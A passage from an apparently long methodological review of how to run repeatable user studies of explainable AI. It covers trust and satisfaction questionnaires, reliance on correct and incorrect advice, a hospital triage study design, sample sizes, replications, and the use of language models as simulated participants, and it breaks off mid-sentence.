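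The 1,485 participants watched trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of a self-driving car and a chatbot. The results supported a newer trust questionnaire that Hoffman and colleagues had recommended, but showed that the older one needed improvement. In an earlier test, the older questionnaire had performed acceptably only when trust and distrust were treated as separate factors.

Scoring trust and distrust separately can reveal different effects. Newen and colleagues found almost identical trust with and without the visual explanation (p = 0.93), but somewhat more distrust with it (p = 0.07). They describe the second result as significant, although their threshold was 0.05. They had also reworded the items to refer to an explanation instead of a system, as in "I can trust this explanation", and a technical error removed one item. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with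 ratings of trust in a model.

Stumpf and colleagues warn that the trust questionnaire from Hoffman and colleagues tends to include concepts other than trust. The 2025 test shows that the questionnaire's items give consistent results and that scores vary with how trustworthy a system is, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. The test also doesn't validate the satisfaction scale, which is a different questionnaire.

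### Forward simulation and comprehension questions

Tests of actual understanding need correct answers. In forward simulation, the model provides them. For the loan model, a test could run as follows:

1. The team explains the four features and the two possible decisions, and gives participants a few practice cases.
2. Participants study some applications together with the model's decisions and explanations.
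3. They see new applications without the decisions and predict what the model will do.
4. A program compares each prediction with the model's real decision, whether or not that decision was right.

The protocol should say whether participants see explanations in step 3, because the explanations may give away the answer. With SHAP, for example, anyone who adds an applicant's attributions to the model's average output gets the model's output for that applicant, and can predict a denial without knowing how the model treats debt. Hiding the explanations in step 3 tests whether people learned something they can apply to new cases, rather than whether they can read the decision off the explanation.

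The choice of cases matters just as much. If the model denies 70 per cent of the test applications, a participant who always predicts a denial scores 70 per cent. Equal numbers of approvals and denials would reduce that score to 50 per cent. The test also needs cases where the model is wrong, because otherwise an experienced loan officer could do well by making good lending decisions and ignoring the model.

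A short test can't reliably distinguish one person's understanding from luck. With ten balanced cases, someone who guesses has a 17 per cent chance of getting at least seven right. With 20 cases, the chance of getting at least 14 right is about 6 per cent. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends that participants also state their confidence and give a reason for each prediction. The reasons can reveal when a correct prediction was based on a false belief, but researchers have to code them by hand using written rules.

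Comprehension questions can test specific knowledge. Stumpf and colleagues describe three levels of understanding: knowing what a system did, why it did it, and what it would do in another situation. For the loan model, a question at the third level could be "Would the model have approved this application if the debt had been 9,000 lower?" The team runs the model on the altered application to get the answer. It should write the answer key, including any alternative answers it will accept, before the study begins.

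Questions should also make clear whether they are about the model or the world. If participants are asked whether rent matters to a loan decision, some may answer about the model and others about lending in general. Stumpf and colleagues advise analysing each question separately, because some are harder than others and a total score can hide a common misunderstanding.

### Reliance on correct and incorrect advice

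To measure reliance on a yes-or-no decision, a team can record whether people switch to the model's answer:

1. The participant reads an application and makes an initial decision.
2. The program shows the model's decision, with or without an explanation.
3. The participant makes a final decision.
4. The program takes the cases where the initial decision differed from the model's and calculates the share in which the participant switched.

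For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight on advice:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}.$$

If an officer first estimates a 40 per cent chance of repayment, the model predicts 60 per cent, and the officer's final estimate is 55 per cent, the weight is $15/20 = 0.75$. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it completely.

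The measure is undefined if the initial estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it is unstable when the two are close. For example, an initial estimate of 59, advice of 60 and a final estimate of 62 give a weight of 3. The protocol should state the smallest gap allowed and how to handle values below 0 or above 1. Capping them after seeing the results could change the average considerably.

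Neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the advice. A weight of 0.75 helps if the best estimate was 58 and does harm if it was 42. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so studies have to separate the results for correct and incorrect advice. Suppose two groups each disagree with the model in 100 cases, and the model is right in 80 of them.

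| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the model was right | 60 of 80 (75%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Switched when the model was wrong | 5 of 20 (25%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Switched overall | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Correct final decisions | 75 | 59 |

The overall switch rates are identical, but only group A distinguishes between good and bad advice. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree would raise the first two rates.

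A study that measures reliance on wrong advice must include enough of it. For a medical example with 20 images, Stumpf and colleagues suggest that the model should make three mistakes, because more could quickly destroy users' trust. Each participant then has at most three chances to follow bad advice, and fewer if their initial answer to any of those images is also wrong. Researchers can get a usable rate by combining many participants, but they can't say much about any one of them.

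Asking for an initial decision may change behaviour, since people may be reluctant to abandon it. Studies that skip this step can record how often the final decision matches the model's, but that includes cases where the participant would have agreed anyway. Stumpf and colleagues also list investment games, in which participants bet points on the model, and delegation tasks, in which they choose which cases to hand over. These methods measure different behaviours, so a bet of 60 points is not equivalent to a switch rate of 60 per cent.

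### Explanations without information

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but contains no new information. *Beyond Satisfaction*, published by Shymanski, Brue and Sen in December 2025, tested whether satisfaction ratings can be used to distinguish such explanations from useful ones. The task was to choose the ages at which people should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to get the highest total payout.

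They divided 189 people equally into three groups. All participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages to claim after each answer. One group received nothing else. Another also received placebic explanations, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. The third received actionable explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then completed ten new scenarios without explanations and filled in a survey with seven-point ratings. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy on the new scenarios.

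| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025) and earned larger bonuses. Its advantage over the group given no explanation was significant for bonuses (p = 0.036) but not for errors (p = 0.073). Placebic explanations were no better than none, and a separate test showed that any difference between these two groups was small.

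Satisfaction with the AI agent was almost the same for both kinds of explanation (p = 0.84). Failing to find a difference doesn't prove two groups are equal, so Shymanski and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. It indicated that the averages were within half a point of each other (p = 0.048). A team that measured only satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the explanations that helped people learn.

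Satisfaction with the agent was measured by averaging ratings of three statements, only one of which was about the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration. The result therefore doesn't show that people can't recognise empty explanations. On another set of statements, about whether the explanations had helped, ratings leaned towards the actionable explanations, but the study could establish neither a difference (p = 0.091) nor equivalence (p = 0.42). A more specific questionnaire or a larger study might have found a difference.

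The timing of the survey also makes its ratings hard to interpret. Participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and rated the explanations afterwards. Those with smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between error and rating was −0.32). They may have recognised what helped them, or they may have given the explanations credit for a good score. Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test. Collecting ratings before the scored test would avoid both effects.

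The experiment is still a strong reason not to use satisfaction in place of a test of understanding. But satisfaction matters too, because people may stop using a system whose explanations annoy them.

### What to freeze

The argument for letting teams adapt questionnaires is that the original wording doesn't suit every explanation. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale repeatedly refers to how the system works, which fits a global explanation. A loan applicant who is told why one application was denied has learned little about how the model works in general, and might rate the explanation poorly even if it answered their question perfectly. The argument against is that small changes, such as the one to item 8, can favour one kind of explanation.

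A team can satisfy both by keeping the original items unchanged and adding its own in a separate block with a separate score. If it has to replace an item, it could give both versions to some participants and report how the answers differ. For the loan model, the protocol could fix the following:

| Choice | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | The eight items from 2018, with only the name of the system filled in; two new items about the individual decision, scored separately |
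| Language | English; for any translation, the full translated text and a second translator's version of it in English |
| Response scale | Five points, all labelled, with 5 for "agree strongly" |
| Item order | The published order for ratings; a random order for test cases, with the seed saved |
| Scoring | The mean of the eight items and the result for each one; a rule for missing answers; switch rates separately for correct and incorrect advice |
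| Timing | Ratings after practice and before the scored test; no test results until the end; any time limits |
| Practice items | Four published cases with feedback, none of which appears in the test |
| Object of each question | The explanation for satisfaction, the loan model for trust, and the model's decision for forward simulation |

The scoring rule needs particular care when the best answer is in the middle of the scale. In the study of counterfactual explanations, participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. If half of them answered −2 and half +2, the average would be 0 although nobody was satisfied. Averaging the distance from 0 instead would give 2, the worst possible score.

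## How must a study with people be run so that another team can repeat it?

Even with an identical questionnaire, a second team would run a different study if it recruited students where the first recruited nurses, showed the model's advice before participants had formed an opinion, or discarded the fastest answers. The protocol has to fix these choices as well as the questions. In 2025, researchers at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, outlined several studies that other teams could reuse. Stumpf and colleagues describe one of them, on triage in an intensive-care unit, in some detail. It is a good starting point, but it leaves open several details that a second team would need.

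### A triage study

One intensive-care bed has become free, and a nurse must choose which of several patients gets it. A model ranks the patients by urgency. The study compares counterfactuals and attributions as ways of explaining why the model put patient A above patient B. The procedure is as follows:

1. The nurse reads about the task, the model and any explanations, and may answer questions about experience.
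2. For each case, the nurse first chooses a patient without help.
3. The program shows the model's ranking, which puts the right patient first in 80 per cent of cases. One group sees only the ranking, one also sees counterfactuals, and one also sees attributions.
4. The nurse makes a final choice.
5. After the last case, the nurse fills in a questionnaire on matters such as trust and satisfaction. The team can also add a forward-simulation task.

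The group that sees only the ranking is the control condition. Its members get the same advice as everyone else, so a difference between groups reflects the explanations. The nurses' first choices show how well they do alone. The team should also compare the final choices with the model's own accuracy of 80 per cent. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged tutors' responses with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. In most conditions, they were less accurate than the AI alone.

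A fourth group could receive explanations with no content, to test whether any benefit comes from the information or just from having more to read. However, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder for users to see how well the system performed. Because such explanations can themselves affect users, the study should still include the group without explanations.

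The table completes the design. The right-hand column contains suggestions, and other entries could be just as defensible.

| Choice | Seminar's outline | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per case | Five in one passage, ten in another | Five |
| Cases per nurse | Open | 20, from a published pool of 60 |
| Wrong advice | 20 per cent | Four of each nurse's 20 cases, all real errors by the model |
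| Right answer | Open | The patient whom at least four of five senior clinicians chose independently |
| Patients compared in an explanation | "Person A" and "Person B" | The model's first and second choices |
| Primary outcome | Several outcomes, none singled out | Accuracy with right and wrong advice, weighted equally |
| Exclusions | Open | Nurses who do not finish, have a logged technical failure, or fail both attention checks |
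| Analysis | Open | Each explanation group against the control group, adjusted for accuracy on first choices |

Using five patients per case instead of ten cuts each nurse's reading from 200 records to 100, but it doubles the chance of a lucky guess. If every nurse saw the same four errors, the study would only show how people react to those four, however many nurses took part. The 60 cases are therefore split into three sets of 20, and each nurse is randomly assigned one set, which brings the number of errors to twelve. The errors should be ones the model made, because an explanation of an invented error would not describe anything the model did.

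Requiring clinicians to agree on the right answer removes the hardest cases. That matters because, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), people may ignore explanations when a case looks obvious. The survey found only one study that reported how clear-cut its cases were. The team should publish the clinicians' votes on all cases, including those it dropped.

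It is easy to overlook how patient B is chosen, which could be the model's second choice or the patient the nurse first picked. Earlier studies had found that people follow wrong advice less often if they decide before they see an explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), this benefit did not appear when the explanation addressed the participant's own decision and explained why the AI's choice was better. The paper suggests that such explanations are more persuasive, even when the advice is wrong. Two teams that both report "contrastive attributions" could therefore find different amounts of overreliance because they chose patient B differently.

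The primary outcome needs care because the model is usually right. Overall accuracy rewards an explanation that simply makes nurses agree more often, as in this invented example:

| | Right when advice is right | Right when advice is wrong | All cases | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 90% | 50% | 82% | 70% |
| With an explanation that increases agreement | 100% | 20% | 84% | 60% |

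Equal weights show that the explanation made nurses worse at catching the model's errors, and catching those errors is a main reason for having a nurse check the model. The team should still report overall accuracy as a secondary outcome, because it is closer to what matters for patients if the real model is wrong as often as it was in the study.

### Model errors and stated accuracy

In the seminar's other medical example, a model sorts images of tumours into five types by how dangerous the tumours are, and tends to confuse types 2 and 3. Experts correct its answers on 20 images, and the team retrains the model on the corrections to see whether it improves. A control group corrects the images without seeing explanations, since the experts' own knowledge might account for the whole improvement.

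To protect participants' trust, Stumpf and colleagues would limit the model to three errors and tell participants in advance that it is well trained but can make mistakes. They do not settle whether participants should be told the model's real accuracy or a preset figure such as 95 per cent.

The accuracy stated to participants can affect the results. Cau (2025) cites six studies to support the claim that a high stated accuracy may make people agree with an AI more often. Participants may also doubt a false figure. If a model were right 95 per cent of the time, the chance of three or more errors in 20 images would be under 8 per cent, so an attentive expert who saw that many would have grounds to doubt the figure.

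A true accuracy figure can also mislead participants. A model may be 95 per cent accurate on all its test data but only 85 per cent accurate on the images the team deliberately picked for the study. It is probably best to tell all groups, in the same words, that the model is right in about 85 per cent of the cases they will see. Telling them that it makes exactly three errors would be a mistake, because they could stop checking after finding the third. If the aim is to imitate a hospital where staff know only the model's general accuracy, the team could state that figure and choose images that match it.

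### Preregistration and sample size

To preregister a study, a team publishes a dated plan of its hypotheses, procedure and analysis before it collects any data. The triage outline shows why this matters, as it names about ten outcomes, from correct choices to workload. If the explanations had no effect at all and the team ran ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one significant result would be

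$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Preregistration lets readers see which main outcome a team chose in advance. Without it, a team could easily choose the outcome afterwards and present that result as its finding. The team can still change its plan, but readers can see the changes. In *Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations*, for example, Barile, Najafian and colleagues state that they slightly changed their registered hypotheses to compare all the methods under study instead of a subset. The plan also has to be specific, because a rule such as "We will exclude inattentive participants" still allows a team to try several definitions of inattention.

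The plan should justify the number of participants. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often express the size as a standardised difference $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

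people. A difference of 0.3 requires about 178 people per group, and a difference of 0.5 requires 64. If nurses' scores had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, a difference of 0.3 would be about 5 points.

The triage study needs three groups of 178 nurses, or 534 in all. It makes two main comparisons, one for each explanation, and testing each at the 2.5 per cent level to limit false positives raises the requirement to about 212 per group, or 636 in all. Adjusting for accuracy on first choices can reduce this number. If that accuracy correlates at 0.5 with the final score, the adjustment removes a quarter of the variance, and about 159 nurses per group are enough.

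Few teams can recruit 477 intensive-care nurses. Those that can't could split recruitment between hospitals under one protocol, or plan for a larger effect and state that they can't detect smaller ones. Showing each nurse cases both with and without explanations would also reduce the number of nurses needed. But nurses who had learned from the explanations how the model works would use that knowledge in the cases without them, so the comparison would understate the effect.

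Many published studies are far smaller. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested whether knowing what an AI partner is doing helps people in a cooperative cooking game. Of the 38 participants, 14 got no explanations, 14 read them and 10 heard them. They had aimed for 30 people, based on similar studies and on how many they could recruit. They report 80 per cent power only for differences with an effect size of at least 0.86 between the control group and the other two combined, and acknowledge that the study was too small to detect medium effects. The figure of 0.86 fits a one-sided test, but they report two-sided tests, for which it would be nearer 0.95.

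Participants who received explanations improved by 9.3 points per session, compared with 4.6 in the control group (p = 0.087). A 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 10.3 points, so the explanations may have slightly slowed learning or more than tripled its speed. Fernandes and Sardinha rightly call the study exploratory.

One effect survived correction for multiple tests. People who heard the explanations felt a weaker bond with the AI than the other groups did. But small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, and exclusions may have contributed to this one. The study assigned people in blocks of six, two to each condition. If that worked as described, the 41 recruits were split 14, 14 and 13, which would mean all three people later excluded came from the audio group. Protocols should require studies to report exclusions separately for each group.

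The study also shows why a team should check that participants notice the explanations. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed them until later sessions, and one had been watching the middle of the screen while the text appeared at the bottom. The audio group had to pass a sound test before playing, but the text group only saw a picture of where the text would appear.

### Participants' expertise

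Studies of explanations often contradict one another, and differences between participants may be part of the reason. Ziadeh and Knoche examined research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's recommendation over one's own judgement. Nine studies found it and four did not. Five of the nine gave crowd workers, who are paid to do small online jobs, tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Studies that found it among experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence.

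Expertise may not explain this pattern, because the experts who showed no automation bias also had realistic tasks and more reason to care about the answer. Most of the studies where the bias appeared also involved predicting the future, which is harder than judging the present. Experts can also rely on AI too little, as they did in *AI Knows Best?*, where novices relied on it more.

Expertise can also change which explanation works best. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) tested explanations of a simulated car's behaviour on 231 people, 46 of whom had some experience of computer science. The more experience people had, the worse text explanations did compared with decision trees and programs. In the cooking game, participants rated their familiarity with video games 8.1 out of 10 on average. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that these experienced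 players quickly worked out a good strategy and had little need for explanations.

Participants' personalities may also affect the results. Cau and Spano (2025) measured need for cognition, or how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence, explanations of single predictions reduced overreliance among people low in this trait but increased it among people high in it. Two teams with different mixes of participants could therefore find opposite average effects even if neither made a mistake.

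Ziadeh and Knoche found that only twelve of the 41 papers they reviewed tested the experts the system was intended for. They recommend reporting participants' knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI separately, using both self-ratings and objective indicators such as years of experience. For the triage study, the protocol could require at least a year in intensive care and balance the groups by length of experience. Crowd workers can stand in for only some users. For a study of hiring software, Stumpf and colleagues suggest asking crowd workers to play job applicants, but doubt that they could play hiring managers properly.

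The protocol should also specify how participants are paid. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people chose to use explanations more often when they were paid more for good performance. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends reporting incentives, recruitment, consent, the number of people in each group and the exact conditions they experienced. It also recommends reporting the precise statistical test and how the team checked the test's assumptions.

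### What happened when teams repeated studies

The most informative series of repetitions concerns group recommenders, which use a rule to combine several people's ratings and choose something for the group, such as a restaurant. The additive rule picks the restaurant with the highest total, least misery picks the one whose lowest rating is highest, and most pleasure picks the one with the highest single rating. In 2019, Tran and colleagues reported that explanations of the additive and majority rules did most to make recommendations seem fair and satisfying.

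In that study, each participant judged several rules and rated the explanations, so a high rating could have reflected approval of the rule. Barile and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with the same scenario of four friends and three restaurants, and the same basic explanations. They added a group without explanations and a group with more detailed ones, and showed each person only one rule. They also asked people to rate the recommendation instead of the explanation, and used a seven-point scale instead of a five-point one.

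Explanations had no detectable effect on perceived fairness, consensus or satisfaction (p = 0.71, 0.87 and 0.86), but the choice of rule had a large effect. As in 2019, people who found a recommendation fair also tended to find it satisfying. However, Tran and colleagues had found that the majority rule did better than least misery, whereas Barile and colleagues found that people considered it less fair. They suggest that participants in the original study used the first explanation they saw as a reference point for the rest. The results can't confirm this because several parts of the design changed at once.

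The same research group then expanded the scenario to five friends, ten restaurants and four patterns of agreement among the friends. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, kept this scenario but measured understanding, using two self-ratings and six questions that had correct answers.

| | 2021 | Larger scenario | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 399 | 288 | 271 |
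| Explanations | None, basic, detailed | None, basic | None, text, text with a chart |
| Outcomes | Fairness, consensus, satisfaction | Fairness, consensus, satisfaction | Actual and perceived understanding |
| Effect of explanations | None found | None found | None found |
| Effect of the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Explanations showed no benefit in three experiments with 958 people, two kinds of scenario and several outcomes. This result may not extend beyond this type of task. In 2021, even the group without explanations saw everyone's ratings, from which a person can often work out why a restaurant won, whereas a loan applicant has no comparable information. The studies could also have missed small effects. With about 90 people per type of explanation, the 2025 experiment had 80 per cent power to detect only differences of roughly 0.42 or more.

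Findings about individual rules depended heavily on the scenario. In the 2021 study, the "most pleasure" rule came last on every outcome, in a scenario where it picked a restaurant that one friend rated 5 and the other three rated 1. In the larger scenario, it was among the best rules for friends with similar tastes. An exact repetition of the 2021 study would probably have confirmed its last place without showing why.

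Exclusion rules can also change which participants are analysed. In the experiment with the larger scenario, they removed more than a quarter of the 388 recruits. Of these, 57 failed an attention check and another 43 finished in under three minutes, the shortest time in the team's trial runs. Another team might have set the limit at two minutes and analysed a noticeably different group.

Examples from other groups are hard to find. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one repetition of a study on trust in automated decisions. Explaining the algorithm increased trust again, but the algorithm's accessibility also mattered for trust, unlike in the original. The learning experiment in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* also held up in a second sample. These are few repetitions, given that Suh and colleagues found 128 papers with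 human evaluations even in their narrow search.

In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports that under 10 per cent of the hundreds of experimental papers he has read in the field had open data. When he asked authors for materials, about 20 per cent sent them within a day, but most never replied. He expects few replications because so many studies use custom models and interfaces that a second team would have to rebuild. His figures come from his own reading, not a systematic sample, but the custom software problem is easy to confirm.

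### Software that stores the procedure

*WebXAII* (Leguy, Jean and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software meant to make studies with people repeatable. A team describes its whole study in a structured text file, including the instructions, questionnaires, cases, time limits and feedback. The program turns the file into a website and records participants' answers. Another team can load the same file instead of rebuilding the interface from a description.

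Leguy and colleagues demonstrated it by re-creating the first of five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues on overreliance on AI. Participants see a maze and choose which of four exits its path leads to. They all practise first alone and then with the AI, getting feedback after each maze, and then do the main task without feedback. The four groups differ in whether the AI only suggests an exit or also highlights the path to it, and in whether the mazes are difficult or a mix of easy and medium.

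Leguy and colleagues tested no new participants, so their work shows that the software can reproduce the procedure but not that the original findings hold. They also lacked the original mazes and generated a few of their own. Repeating the study fully would require the original mazes or a rule for making equally difficult ones, so a team should publish its test cases along with its configuration file.

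WebXAII can't yet run the fifth study, in which participants choose whether to see explanations, because it doesn't support choices that affect later steps. For the same reason, it could probably show every nurse in the triage study a prepared comparison of the model's first and second choices, but not one that depends on which patient the nurse picked. The team must also compute all model outputs in advance, which rules out conversations with a language model but guarantees that everyone sees the same explanations.

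### Repeatability and realism

A strictly standardised study may be easy to repeat, yet its results may not hold in practice. In the triage study, nurses work through tidy records without interruptions, and no patient suffers if they choose badly. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, 2022) supports this objection. It tested three popular explanation methods in a setting that matched their intended use and found no evidence that they added anything useful to the task. Its conclusions differed drastically from those of earlier work.

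The result is a strong argument against generalising from simplified tasks, but a weaker one against fixed protocols, because a protocol can specify real users, real data and a real workplace as precisely as a laboratory task. Amarasinghe presents the more realistic design as a template for other studies, but it can serve as one only if its details are recorded. Otherwise, nobody could tell which difference between two studies changed the conclusion.

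Some kinds of realism reduce a team's control over the study. Emergencies interrupt nurses at different times, and hospitals have different patients and rules. A team can't standardise these conditions, but it can record them and repeat the study at several sites. If an explanation helps at all six hospitals in a study despite their differences, that is better evidence for its use than six identical laboratory results.

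A second team could also make a standardised study more realistic by changing only one condition, such as time pressure, and keeping the same triage cases, groups and primary outcome. *AI Knows Best?* raises the question of whether overloaded educators would simply follow the AI and skip its explanations, and nurses might do the same. The team should randomly assign some nurses to the original procedure and others to a version with a time limit. If the explanations help only without the limit, time pressure is the likely cause. If they help in neither version, the original finding is in doubt. Barile and colleagues could not tell these cases apart because they did not rerun the original design alongside their own.

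## Can language models stand in for human participants?

The triage study needs about 477 intensive-care nurses, and a team repeating it must recruit as many again. A language model can answer the same questions within hours and at low cost, and another team can run the same model on the same prompts. Researchers call these simulated respondents silicon participants. If they ranked explanations as people do, a team could test twenty explanation methods before recruiting anyone.

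An early version of the idea, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), used small programs instead of language models. It trained them on the information that participants would see and used their accuracy to choose which explanations to test in a real study. *ConSim* (2025) gives language models a forward-simulation task. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though agreement varied between models and settings.

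### Five studies and fourteen models

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley ran the broadest test on explanations so far in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026). They adapted five published human studies and gave them to 14 language models. For each model, they averaged the results for each kind of explanation, ranked the averages, and compared the ranking with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

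| Task | What changed for the models | Average correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule from explained examples | An invented rule with unnamed features replaced one about blood alcohol | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) |
| Predicting incomes with AI advice | Reconstructed cases, because the originals were unavailable | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) |
| Rating interest in a recommended film | Six of the 21 explanations, described in text, with a placeholder for the title | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) |
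| Improving a diabetes classifier | Five written proposals replaced work in an interactive program | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) |
| Rating plans for getting a loan approved | German credit data replaced the original materials | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) |

The overall average was 0.65, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.67. Individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human ranking exactly on the first two tasks but scored −0.50 on improving the classifier, so a model's success on one task does not reliably predict its success on another.

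Kenny and colleagues also measured how many samples a stable ranking needs. With 100 samples, the models recovered about 93 per cent of the pairwise orderings in their respective full results, and with 300 about 97 per cent. This measure doesn't compare the models' orderings with the human ones, so a model that consistently ranked explanations in the wrong order would still do well on it.

### When a ranking survives biased answers

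A model's averages can be wrong while its ranking is right. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the human averages for two explanations, and let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ be the model's errors on them. The model is certain to keep the human order if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|.$$

In the learning task, people scored 63.6 per cent with counterfactual explanations and 61.4 per cent with causal ones. Suppose a model scores 5 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 8 too high with causal ones. Its averages are then 68.6 and 69.4, which reverses the order because the errors differ by 3 points and the human averages by only 2.2. If the errors were 5 and 6, the order would hold. It would also hold if they were 8 and 5, because the errors would then widen the gap. Sampling the model more times would not correct a reversal, because it would only give a more precise estimate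 of the same biased averages.

Nobody can check the condition without human data, but it suggests that silicon participants are most reliable when human differences are large. Kenny and colleagues found some support for this. Across 26 pairs of conditions, more models reproduced the human order when the human gap was larger (a correlation of 0.54, though many of the pairs overlap). Unfortunately, a small human study can also detect large differences. Silicon participants are least dependable for small differences, which require larger and more expensive human studies.

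### How strong is the evidence?

Three of the five tasks compare only three conditions, which can be ranked in six ways. One of these matches the human ranking, two have a correlation of 0.5 with it, two have −0.5 and one has −1. A model that ranked at random would therefore get a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time.

The 14 models produced 42 results on these three tasks, of which 39 were positive and 18 were perfect. Guessing would give about 21 and 7. This would be overwhelming evidence if the results were independent. But the models saw much the same materials and probably learned from similar text, so one quirk of a task could shift all their results in the same direction. If they behaved like a single model, three positive results would occur by luck one time in eight. The film task is stronger evidence, because a random ranking of six conditions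 would reach 0.76 only about one time in twenty.

The loan task hardly tests whether the model agrees with people. Kenny and colleagues correlated the size of the changes in each plan with the model's stated willingness to carry it out, and counted a correlation in the expected direction as success. A program that rated plans strictly by the size of their changes would score 1.00, even though people's willingness was only moderately related to size. The overall average would be 0.68 without this task, so the headline figure doesn't depend on it.

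They also dropped a second version of the income task, which involved guessing professions from biographies, from the main results because the models were already accurate without help. They dropped a second measure of plan size after seeing the data. They disclosed both decisions, and both are reasonable, but another team might have decided differently.

The intervals are calculated as if the human rankings were known exactly, but the human averages also come from samples, and some of the differences between them may be due to chance. Suppose the true gap between counterfactual and causal explanations is 2.2 points and each human average has a standard error of 2 points. A repetition with new people would then reverse the order about 22 per cent of the time, so a model that disagrees with the published ranking may occasionally be right.

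### Human studies as programs

Silicon participants also make it possible to run a published procedure from start to finish. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, present HumanStudyProgram, which turns a paper and its supplementary files into a program. The program has two commands for dealing with participants: Show presents information, and Ask poses a question and collects the answer. Ordinary Python code does the rest, such as assigning people to groups. The triage study could run like this:

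1. Show presents the patients' records, and Ask collects the first choice.
2. The code looks up the model's ranking and the explanation for the participant's group.
3. Show presents both, and Ask collects the final choice.
4. Ask poses the questionnaire items with memory switched off, so that one answer cannot influence the next.

The code can branch, so step 2 could compare the model's choice with the nurse's, which WebXAII probably could not do. The software records each participant's settings, everything the participant saw, the raw answer and the program's interpretation of it. It handles only text-based studies, so a study of heatmaps would need another tool.

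Twelve social scientists tried the software on studies they knew well. It flagged 98 missing, unclear or conflicting details, between 4 and 15 per study, and each researcher needed about 20 minutes to review them. In one case, the scale in a paper's method section did not match the one used in the experiment. These flags may be the most useful result for reproducibility, since they expose gaps in a protocol before anyone tries to repeat the study.

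The trial tested whether the programs ran and were useful, but not whether the simulated answers resembled human ones. A team with some of the same members tested that with a similar system in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026). They rebuilt 12 classic studies in psychology and economics and ran them with ten language models. Where the human participants had shown an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54 per cent were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect.

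Prompts that describe the participant helped little. Telling the model to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 of the 45 hypotheses and worsened it on 15. Adding details such as age and occupation helped slightly on average, while adding a life story made no overall difference. These studies show that a convincing persona does not guarantee human-like results, though none of them were about explanations.

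False positives may be a bigger problem than missed effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 earlier studies in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent, depending on the model, of the effects that had not been significant in people. In research on explanations, "no detectable effect" is a common and important finding, as in the three restaurant experiments. If language models had replaced the participants in those experiments, the results might well have shown that explanations helped.

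### Combining simulated and human answers

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulated answers as evidence. A team can check that a model matches people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. They consider this useful for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, because nothing guarantees that the match carries over. The alternative is statistical calibration, which uses some human answers to correct a larger set of simulated ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

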